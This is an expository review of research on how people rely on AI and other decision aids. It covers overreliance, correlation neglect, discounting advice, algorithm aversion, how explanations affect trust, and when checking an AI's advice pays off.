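People who answer a question at once and in complete sentences usually know something about it, while people who are guessing tend to hesitate, so listeners can use speed and fluency as rough signs of competence. A language model writes just as fluently when it invents an answer, so anyone who judges it by these signs will be misled on the questions it cannot answer.

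*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI advice changes people's willingness to admit ignorance. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI model would be wrong. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Stronger models were often right on all but the hardest question, so the experiments do not indicate how often chatbots err in ordinary use.

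In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
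|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 3, every question came with a reminder of the payment rule. In Study 4, people saw the AI's answer without asking for it, which made little difference. Only Study 2 included confidence ratings. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with AI.

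Money made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments, by five to seven percentage points. When they could choose whether to consult the model, money made them consult it less often in Study 2 (on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44) and Study 3 (4.53 instead of 5.27). It also made them decline to answer more often in Studies 3 and 4, though they still declined far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would have a smaller effect on declining when AI was available, but found no evidence for this.

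Under the payment rule, answering pays only if one is more likely to be right than wrong. The averages for Study 4 imply that, over the six questions, people with AI lost about 39 cents and people without it lost about 4 cents. The participants may not have been careless, though, because they had no way of knowing that someone had picked the questions to defeat the model, and a person who expects a chatbot to be right about most trivia has reason to answer. In the terms used earlier, they overrelied by outcome, but whether they overrelied by policy depends on what they could have known about the model. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that such reliance cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but that argument holds only with hindsight.

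Their stronger argument is that people with AI gave fewer right answers than people without it, even though they answered more questions, so the advice must have replaced answers that some of them would have got right. Capraro told IBM's site IBM Think that this looked more like outsourcing the judgment than adding a second opinion. But no group in the experiments received the same wrong answers from a person or a search engine, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

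These results also don't show that fluency is the cause. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond, but they allow that people may instead trust the AI, or find it easier to commit to an answer once they have one in front of them. Shaw and Nave also discuss fluency, but neither study varied it. To isolate its effect, an experiment would have to give people the same wrong answer in either halting or polished prose, or after either a long or a short delay.

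### Agreement that confirms nothing

People can also go wrong when the aid agrees with them. Suppose a clerk and a program answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree in 68% of cases and are right in 64/68, or about 94%, of those. The clerk can therefore reasonably become much more confident when the program agrees with her.

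If the two judges always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and their shared answer is still right only 80% of the time. If half of each judge's errors coincide with the other's, both are wrong in 10% of cases and both are right in 70%, so when they agree, they are right 70/80, or 87.5%, of the time. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes correlation neglect as the error people make when they mistake agreement for independent corroboration.

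In this example, correlation neglect doesn't change the clerk's answer, but it makes her more confident in it than she should be. This matters if her confidence determines what she does next. For example, a physician who orders a second test whenever she sees more than a 10% chance of error would order it if she were 80% confident in her diagnosis but skip it if she were 94% confident. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, describes a similar case in which a radiologist takes a mistaken diagnosis as verified because the AI agrees with it.

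Correlation neglect can also change the answer when evidence varies in strength. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a worker and an AI system that each hold a set of clues about a yes-or-no question. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the worker already has. Each party adds up its clues into a single number, its log-odds, which is positive if the clues favour "yes" and larger the more strongly they do so. The worker then decides by the sign of

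(weight on own evidence × own log-odds) + (weight on the AI × the AI's log-odds)

A worker who accounts for the clues she shares with the AI gives the two sources the weights that make her most accurate, so the AI can't reduce her accuracy on average. If she ignores the overlap, she adds the AI's number to her own and counts the shared clues twice. When those clues are misleading, they may then outweigh other clues of hers that pointed the right way.

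Kong and colleagues' formulas show how much this matters for a worker who is right 80% of the time alone and completely neglects the overlap. With an overlap of 90%, an AI that is right less than about 77% of the time makes her less accurate than she is alone, and an AI that is right more than about 81% of the time is more accurate alone than she is with its help. The two together are more accurate than either alone only between those values. With an overlap of 50%, any AI that is better than chance makes her more accurate, and the two together are more accurate than the AI alone until its accuracy reaches about 86%.

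These losses are small, however. With 90% overlap, the worst AI for her, which is right about two thirds of the time, lowers her accuracy from 80% to 79%. The model therefore suggests that misplaced confidence, as in the example of the two judges, is a bigger concern than double-counting that turns right answers into wrong ones.

In this model, one mistake can partly offset another. If the same worker gives the AI half the weight she would give to independent evidence, she counts the shared clues one and a half times instead of twice. The AI then helps her once it is right about 74% of the time. If the AI were weak and mostly repeated what she already knew, raising her trust to the level its accuracy seems to justify would therefore make her decisions worse.

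Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two language models. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect, but there was too little overlap to show how far people allowed for it. Estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and ranged from about 20% in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning. Kong and colleagues' model implies that an AI can hurt people who don't realise it is telling them what they already know. Zewe presents this as a key finding, but the data do not show it happening.

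### Keeping one's own answer

The clearest bias in the ChatBench data was giving the AI's advice too little weight. Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave it about 29% of the weight an ideal reasoner would have. Even so, across 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people, accuracy was 61% alone and 82% with the AI. People using GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone.

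Psychologists who study advice between people call this tendency egocentric discounting. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal reporting that people typically move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's answer, when averaging the two would be more accurate. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) proposed that people do this because they know the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's. For example, someone who estimates a distance at 300 km may remember driving it in three hours, but not know why an adviser says 400 km.

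Discounting advice loses more accuracy when the adviser is better. If the person and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, moving halfway to the advice cuts the person's expected squared error by 50%, and moving only a third of the way still cuts it by 44%. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, moving 80% of the way is best and cuts the expected squared error by 80%, while moving a third of the way cuts it by only 53%.

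If people discount advice because they have reasons for their own view, they should discount it less when they have no such reasons. The results from the film questions, where few people knew the answers, fit this prediction. So do the results from Jones and colleagues' students. When they felt least sure of the answer, most of them followed an assistant they barely trusted.

The estimate of 0.29 may exaggerate how much participants discounted the AI's answers. Kong and colleagues calculated the weight each answer deserved from the model's success rate on that question over up to 50 attempts. Participants saw only one response, so they could not know this rate. An ideal reasoner with the same information might also have given the AI less weight.

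A simulation in the same paper points to both undertrust and missing information. When a person and the AI disagreed, the simulation replaced the person's choice with whichever answer was more likely to be correct, based on the person's stated confidence and the AI's success rate on that question. This rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for people, and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8b, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because people could read the weaker model's answers and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

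### Leaving an algorithm after seeing it err

People may also give up on an aid altogether. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well students in a business programme would do. A statistical model made the same forecasts, and some participants first saw how its predictions compared with the actual results. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. In the first study, about two thirds of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, but only about a quarter of those who had seen it perform did so. The model was more accurate than the participants, and many who rejected it had seen it outperform them.

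People may reject a useful aid because they notice its errors without comparing them with their own. If an aid is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and its user in 30, the user will see 20 failures and may conclude that the aid doesn't work, even though they would have made more errors without it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who had made the same mistake. This may be because people expect a person to learn from mistakes and a machine to repeat them.

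Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported what looks like the opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They gave people identical advice but attributed it to either an algorithm or other people. In one experiment, participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, and the average weight of advice was 0.45 when they believed the source was an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it was human. Even at 0.45, participants on average gave their own estimates more weight than the advice, so people can prefer algorithmic advice to human advice and still discount it.

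Differences in what participants knew explain most of the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Neither had the comparison group in Dietvorst and colleagues' study, and most of that group also chose the model. The alternative to the algorithm also differed. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between a model and their own judgment, and Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people faced that choice.

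People do not always abandon an algorithm after seeing it make errors. In Shaw and Nave's third study, participants who received payment and feedback learned repeatedly that the chatbot had given them wrong answers, but they followed its right answers more often than participants who received neither. They could decide on each problem whether to follow the chatbot, and could check its arithmetic with some effort. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study had to choose one source for a whole set of forecasts, and nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known. A study in which the same people make both kinds of choice would be useful, since payment alone may explain part of the difference.

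The type of task also matters. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people were less willing to rely on algorithms for tasks they saw as subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks they saw as objective, such as analysing data. Estimating body weight belongs with the objective tasks. Predicting a business student's prospects probably falls somewhere in between, because people may believe that a personal impression reveals something about an applicant that a formula would miss.

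Expertise makes people rely more on their own judgment. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their work, gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a language model. In that study, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. In one condition, participants saw only the model's verdict, which was right on 80% of the items.

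With these verdicts, the tutors were right 70.3% of the time and the other participants 74.2%. Both groups would have scored higher by copying the model. When the model was right, the tutors answered correctly about 79% of the time and the others about 87% (inferred from the figures). When it was wrong, the tutors gave the same wrong answer 66.0% of the time and the others 75.5%. Much of this agreement was coincidence, since participants who saw no verdict also got more than half of these items wrong.

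The greater independence of the tutors in Chen and colleagues' study helped them avoid some bad advice but made them miss more good advice, because good advice was four times as common. Their independence might have helped overall if they had been better judges than the other participants, but without the model they were right 69.6% of the time and the others 71.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their training may have given them firmer views without making those views more accurate. The tutors were also about 17 years younger on average than the other participants, so training may not be the only reason the two groups differed.

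## How an explanation raises or lowers trust

People tend to trust a decision aid somewhat more when they receive an explanation of it, but the effect is small on average and varies widely. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, mainly on systems other than generative AI, and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). In a comparison of two groups of equal size, one with an explanation and one without, such a correlation would correspond to a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations.

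The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average correlation, but the correlations vary much more from study to study. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the underlying correlations at 0.009. If these correlations are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38. An explanation might therefore make almost no difference to trust in one setting and about twice the average difference in another.

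The correlation also doesn't establish that explanations cause trust. In a survey, people who like a system may give high ratings both for how well they understand it and for how much they trust it. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets an explanation, but the pooled figure combines experiments and surveys.

A more recent experiment, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), found a much larger effect. Participants made loan decisions with two AI systems and then rated their trust on a five-point scale. Average trust was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with a contextual one and 4.22 with an interactive one. The gap between the lowest and highest averages is about 1.8 standard deviations, more than four times the typical difference implied by Atf and Lewis's correlation. The effect may vary this much partly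 because explanations affect trust in several ways, some of which can lower it.

### Being able to predict the system

A clerk who learns that a program refuses anyone with two missed payments and no guarantor can predict its answer for the next such applicant. If explanations build trust by making systems predictable, trust should rise when the system behaves as the explanation led people to expect, and fall when it doesn't. Trust should also fall if the explanation lets people predict the system's mistakes.

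Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance of a content-based art recommender*, tested whether people would trust a program more if they could see the reasons for its recommendations. The program suggested works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, based on how each person had rated other works. Participants used it to choose six artworks for a short presentation about their taste. For 19 of the 60 people in the analysis, each recommendation had a "why?" link that listed the features the work shared with others the person had liked. Another 19 saw a percentage showing the program's confidence that the work would interest them, and 22 saw neither.

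The explanations helped people understand the program. Those who had them rated their understanding at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for those without, and in interviews they described more accurately how the program worked. Some used this knowledge to steer the program. They liked Asian art but did not want only Asian art, so they gave some of it lower ratings than they otherwise would have.

It is less clear that the explanations made people trust the program more. Median trust was 4.7 out of 7 with explanations and 4.2 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. People with explanations did choose more of the recommended works (a median of two out of six, compared with one). But about half of each group said they would rather let the program narrow down a further choice than browse a catalogue themselves.

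With about 20 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed an effect of the average size that Atf and Lewis found. The researchers also excluded 22 of the original 82 participants, including anyone in the "why?" group who never opened an explanation. Those who remained in that group may have been more curious about the program than people in the other groups, which could have exaggerated the benefits of explaining it.

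### Signs of competence and good faith

People may also treat an explanation as evidence about the system's makers. They may see a detailed account of the method as a sign of competence, and a statement of purpose as a sign of good intentions. If so, these explanations should raise trust, while one that looks careless or reveals a conflict of interest should lower it, such as when an automated mortgage adviser turns out to favour lenders who pay commission.

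Cramer and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Benbasat on an online adviser that recommended digital cameras. Explanations of *how* it reached a recommendation increased people's belief that it was competent and acting in their interests. Explanations of *why* it asked its questions and made its recommendations increased only the belief that it was acting in their interests. Explanations of trade-offs, such as a higher price for more zoom, increased belief in the adviser's integrity. An overall trust score might not show these differences.

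People can also form a view of the motives behind a system without knowing how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna by Cech and Wagner, in which residents helped design a tool that shows people their carbon footprints. Participants appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool calculated its results, but the explanation had little effect on their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers, rather than a company seeking profit, had made it.

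Information about accuracy gives more direct evidence of competence. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports randomised experiments with laypeople that compared the effects of a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed for themselves. They measured how much people said they trusted the model and how much they relied on it, meaning how often they changed their predictions to match it. Both kinds of accuracy had an effect, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on what people observed. Users may therefore give less weight to a maker's claims once they can see results. Users who rarely learn the outcome, such as loan clerks, have little besides those claims to go on.

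Showing people how certain a program is can lower their trust in it. In Cramer and colleagues' experiment, the percentages showing the program's certainty were mostly below 50%, because it had little data on each person's taste. One participant liked a work given 8% and disliked one given 27%. Some participants said that knowing the program was unsure made them less inclined to trust it, although another was glad that it did not push its recommendations. Median trust was 3.8 in this group and 4.2 in the group that saw neither percentages nor explanations, but this difference was not significant either.

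### A fair procedure and a disappointing grade

According to procedural justice theory, people can accept a bad outcome if they consider the procedure behind it fair. Explaining the procedure should therefore matter most to people who are unhappy with the result. An explanation should lower trust if it reveals that the procedure is arbitrary or biased.

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested this idea in an online course where students graded each other's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient and inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to see one of three messages with their final grade. One group read only that their peers had given them this grade. A second group also read a short explanation of the adjustment. A third group saw this explanation, each peer's grade, and how the algorithm had adjusted those grades.

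Learners had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if the grade they gave themselves was more than two points higher than the one they received. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What learners saw | Disappointed learners | Other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Final grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Final grade, procedure and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

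When learners saw only the grade, the disappointed ones trusted the system much less than the others. This gap disappeared among learners who read about the procedure, and returned among those who also saw the individual grades. Averaged over all learners, trust did not differ significantly between the three messages.

Kizilcec concludes that explaining the procedure restored the trust of disappointed learners. The results fit this conclusion, but the evidence is weaker than the vanishing gap suggests. The gap shrank by 1.18 points, of which 0.70 came from higher trust among disappointed learners and 0.48 from lower trust among the others. Kizilcec treats the second change as noise, and it may be, but then part of the shrinking gap is noise too. The study also had only 103 learners across six groups. Its reported tests compare disappointed learners with the others who saw the same message,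 so they don't directly test whether disappointed learners trusted the system more after reading about the procedure.

Kizilcec also measured trust broadly, averaging learners' answers to four questions: whether the grading was fair, whether it was accurate, whether they trusted their peers to grade fairly, and how well they understood how the grade was calculated. An explanation could raise this score just by improving understanding.

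### When more information lowers trust

An explanation may also contain more than people can take in. If so, trust should rise with the first pieces of information and fall when further detail confuses people.

Kizilcec got the idea for the experiment from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. Students with harsh graders complained. The instructor's promise of a statistical correction reassured them, but they were upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades side by side. Similarly, among the disappointed learners in the online course, trust averaged 3.72 for those who read only about the procedure and 2.77 for those who saw all the grades. Kizilcec suggests that trust may be highest at a moderate level of transparency.

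Confusion is one possible reason, since learners who saw the individual grades reported understanding the system less well than those who had read only about the procedure. But the longer message also revealed how peers' grades differed, and a learner who sees grades of 9, 8 and 4 may start to wonder about the person who gave the 4. Kizilcec acknowledges that the extra detail may have drawn attention away from the fairness of the procedure and back to the disappointing result. To distinguish this effect from confusion, an experiment would have to add detail about the procedure without revealing anything new about the grades.

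Evidence from recommendation systems suggests that explanations can be counterproductive when people find them hard to understand. Cramer and colleagues cite a study by Herlocker and colleagues that compared 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation. A simple chart of other users' ratings persuaded people most, while some difficult explanations, such as those based on correlations, made people less willing to accept the recommendation. The right level of detail also depends on the reader. In Cramer and colleagues' experiment, some participants didn't know what a "militia painting" was, while an art expert found the label too simple.

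### Reasons and limits that users dislike

People who understand an explanation may still object to what it reveals. Their trust should fall when the explanation shows that the system relies on features they consider irrelevant, crude or unfair, or that it has limits they had not suspected.

Cramer and colleagues think this may be one reason explanations did not clearly increase trust in their experiment. The program matched artworks by features such as artist, place and theme, but participants often liked a picture for its colours or sense of movement, or because it reminded them of a family story. Explanations made this mismatch visible even when participants liked the recommended work. Some participants also objected that the program considered only one or two features. They were mistaken, because the explanation listed only the features that the work shared with others they had liked.

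Anand and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar features might make a physician distrust an accurate system. An experiment with an image classifier gives this some support. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate they had seen it to be.

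A warning about a system's limits, meant to make people careful, could lead them to trust it more. Cramer and colleagues cite research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might make errors, even when the extra trust was not warranted. Perhaps errors seem less alarming when people know the reason for them, or people take an admission of weakness as a sign of honesty.

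### Explanations with no content

An explanation may also raise trust even when it adds no information. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which they already knew.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to use it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten people received no explanations, ten received explanations of how the app used her details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and ten received "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but almost no content. For example, they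 read that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who read the empty explanations and all ten who read the real ones. Eight of the people who read the empty explanations felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six who read the real explanations and two who had none.

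The app recommended a salad for lunch even though the mother disliked it. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. This result may not be a pure placebo effect, because one of the supposedly empty explanations included a promise that the recommended meal would bring the best result. Some participants who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

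Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small, and all the participants had a background in IT, so their results are preliminary. But they expose a weakness in many experiments on explanation. If an experiment only compares people who get an explanation with people who get none, a rise in trust could come from the explanation's content or merely from being given a reason. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a group that receives an empty explanation, like the placebo group in a medical trial.

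A rise in trust after an empty explanation is a warning because the same explanation, such as "the algorithm calculated it", could accompany any system. A company could use it to win trust for a bad product as easily as for a good one. People trusted Eiband and colleagues' app even though it had no algorithm. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that the app never made.

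### From explanation to good use

A common argument for explaining decision aids rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: explanations help users understand the aid, understanding leads them to trust it, and trust leads them to use it well.

Explanations can improve understanding, as they did in Cramer and colleagues' experiment, but people are poor judges of whether they have understood. Among the 21 participants whose interviews the researchers scored, how well people thought they understood the program did not correlate with how well they did understand it. The nutrition app's users felt informed by explanations that contained almost no information. So when people report on a questionnaire that an explanation helped them understand, their answers are weak evidence that it did.

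The claim that understanding produces trust has less support. In Cramer and colleagues' experiment, people who felt they understood the program also tended to trust it, but the explanations that improved understanding did not clearly increase trust. People who liked the program may simply have rated both their understanding and their trust highly. Understanding also should not always produce trust, since someone who comes to understand a bad system should trust it less. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues, who similarly argue that interpretable models can create distrust as well as trust, and that they are valuable because they let users decide which is appropriate.

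People who trust a system more tend to be more willing to use it. In the art experiment, trust had a correlation of 0.81 with people's intention to use the program again. But people can use a system more without using it well. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without assessing its advice. A trust rating also doesn't measure whether an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong.

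Measuring average trust can even make the worse explanation look better. Suppose a bank tests two programs, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and its clerks rate their trust in both at 4 out of 7. An empty explanation raises both ratings, and so the average, to 5. An informative explanation raises trust in the better program to 6 and lowers trust in the worse one to 2, so the average stays at 4. Yet only the informative explanation helps clerks tell the programs apart, and it succeeds partly by making them distrust the worse one.

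Some evidence suggests that real explanations can have this effect. *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence of a content-based recommender* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the art program, compared how competent people thought the program was with how well it had served them. The two were related only among people who could see the reasons for its recommendations. Although the explanations did not clearly raise average trust, they may have helped people judge whether the program deserved it.

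## When an explanation helps people catch errors

An explanation can improve decisions without changing how much people trust an aid overall, by showing them that a particular piece of advice is wrong. This only works if people check the advice and the check reveals the error. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how often it reveals an error.

### When checking pays

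A person gains from checking a piece of advice if

(chance the advice is wrong) × (chance a check reveals the error) × (loss from an error) > verification cost

where the verification cost is the time and effort of a check, expressed in money. Suppose a program assigns a company's invoices to accounts and gets 20% of them wrong. Each mistake that gets through costs $1. A bookkeeper who looks up the contract behind an invoice finds 90% of the mistakes, so a check is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × $1, or 18 cents. If looking up the contract takes 25 cents' worth of her time, she does best to accept everything the program suggests, and one invoice in five ends up in the wrong account.

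If the program quotes the line of the contract that supports its suggestion, the bookkeeper can quickly compare that line with the invoice. This cuts the cost of a check to 10 cents, which makes checking worthwhile. A different explanation might list the words on the invoice that most influenced the program. If reading that list also costs 10 cents but reveals only 10% of the errors, reading it is worth only 2 cents, so she should ignore it.

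The rule assumes that the bookkeeper can correct every error she detects and that checking never leads her to reject a correct suggestion. If she can find the right account for only half of the errors she detects, checking the quoted line is worth 9 cents, which is less than it costs. If checking instead led her to reject 5% of the program's correct suggestions, she would lose 0.8 × 0.05 × $1, or 4 cents per invoice, and the value of a check would fall from 18 cents to 14.

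A check is worth less when the advice is usually right. If the program were wrong only 5% of the time, a check would be worth only 4.5 cents, which is less than even the 10-cent check costs.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, and the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. People would have scored higher just by following such an AI more often.

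Bansal and colleagues chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some read 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews and judged whether each was positive or negative, and others answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions, and people in pilot studies had scored within three percentage points of it.

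Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews, and for the law school questions it was a short argument that the researchers had prepared.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. In all three tasks, no kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than showing them just the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

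Highlights that a researcher picked by hand did no better than those the AI generated, which suggests that poor explanations were not the problem. For the law school questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so a participant who received wrong advice also read a competent argument for it. Such an argument takes time to read and may make the error harder to see.

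The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlighting were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have relied less on the AI after seeing it make mistakes that were obvious mainly because the reviews were easy.

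Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. On the law school questions, which had four options, someone who rejected a wrong answer still had to find the right one.

Confidence may have been hard to improve on because it gives people information about the chance that the advice is wrong, which is the first term of the rule. Suppose the invoice program is 95% sure of one suggestion and 60% sure of another, and its confidence is accurate. A check that reveals 90% of errors is then worth 4.5 cents for the first suggestion and 36 cents for the second, so the bookkeeper can save her 25-cent checks for the doubtful invoices. An explanation has to help her beyond what she can already do with the confidence scores.

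### A model that people could read

Bansal and colleagues' highlighting came from a method that approximates what influenced a complex model. A possible remedy is to use a model simple enough for people to read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated property prices with a model's help. The researchers varied how many features the model used and whether participants could see how it worked.

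Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that, as expected, people who saw a clear model with few features could better anticipate its predictions. The researchers did not find that these people followed the predictions more closely. These participants were also less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, which the researchers suggest was because they had too much information to take in.

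Suppose a model adds a fixed amount to a flat's price for every bathroom. A buyer who can read the formula can work out the model's price for a tiny flat with three bathrooms. But she may be so busy following the calculation that she doesn't ask whether anyone would pay that much for such a flat. Predicting a model's answer is different from judging whether it is right, and concentrating on the first may distract people from the second.

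### Mazes of three sizes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that such results were disappointing because the explanations had saved people little effort. Reading an argument about a law school question, for example, may take as much thought as answering the question. On their account, people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with a task against those of accepting the advice, though not necessarily consciously. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

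Five studies used mazes, which could be made harder without requiring special knowledge. In the first, 340 people had to decide which of four exits was connected to the start. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For half of the participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

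Without a highlighted path, people followed wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, highlighting led people to follow wrong suggestions less often and be more accurate overall.

An explanation changes what people should do only if it makes checking worthwhile when it wasn't before. Anyone can quickly check a suggestion in a small maze without help. In a maze of 2,500 squares, a person would have to search for the path themselves to check a suggestion, but with the path highlighted they only have to look for a place where it crosses a wall.

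The second study gives the best evidence that the effort of checking matters. Some participants got the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") instead of a highlighted line. The list contained the same information but was much harder to check. In both medium and large mazes, people given the list followed wrong suggestions more often than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as those who saw no path.

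In an exploratory third study, the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. The group was very small, and the researchers compared it partly with participants from the earlier studies. The blue line also effectively labels the advice as wrong. A real system that could detect crossings this reliably could usually correct its path.

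The fourth study varied the benefit of checking by paying its 114 participants 1 cent for each large maze they solved correctly in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer wrong AI suggestions when the bonus was higher. If they expected the AI to be wrong a fifth of the time, a check that caught every error would have been worth 0.2 cents on average with the low bonus and 10 cents with the high one.

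In the last study, people gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more effort. The 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for solving it with an explanation. On average, they gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

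Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice, and their results support this for mazes. But they built the mazes so that every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake, which they acknowledge real systems rarely provide. The experiments show that people use an easy and reliable check when they have one, but leave open whether ordinary explanations provide such a check.

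### The claim that only verification helps

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, argues more broadly that explanations help people and AI together do better than either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld concede that this may seem self-evident, but point out that most research on explanation has pursued other goals, such as models that people can read or accurate accounts of how a model reasons.

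To support the claim, they compiled published experiments covering 29 tasks and judged whether the explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answers.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Tasks | Tasks where people with explained advice beat both people alone and the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

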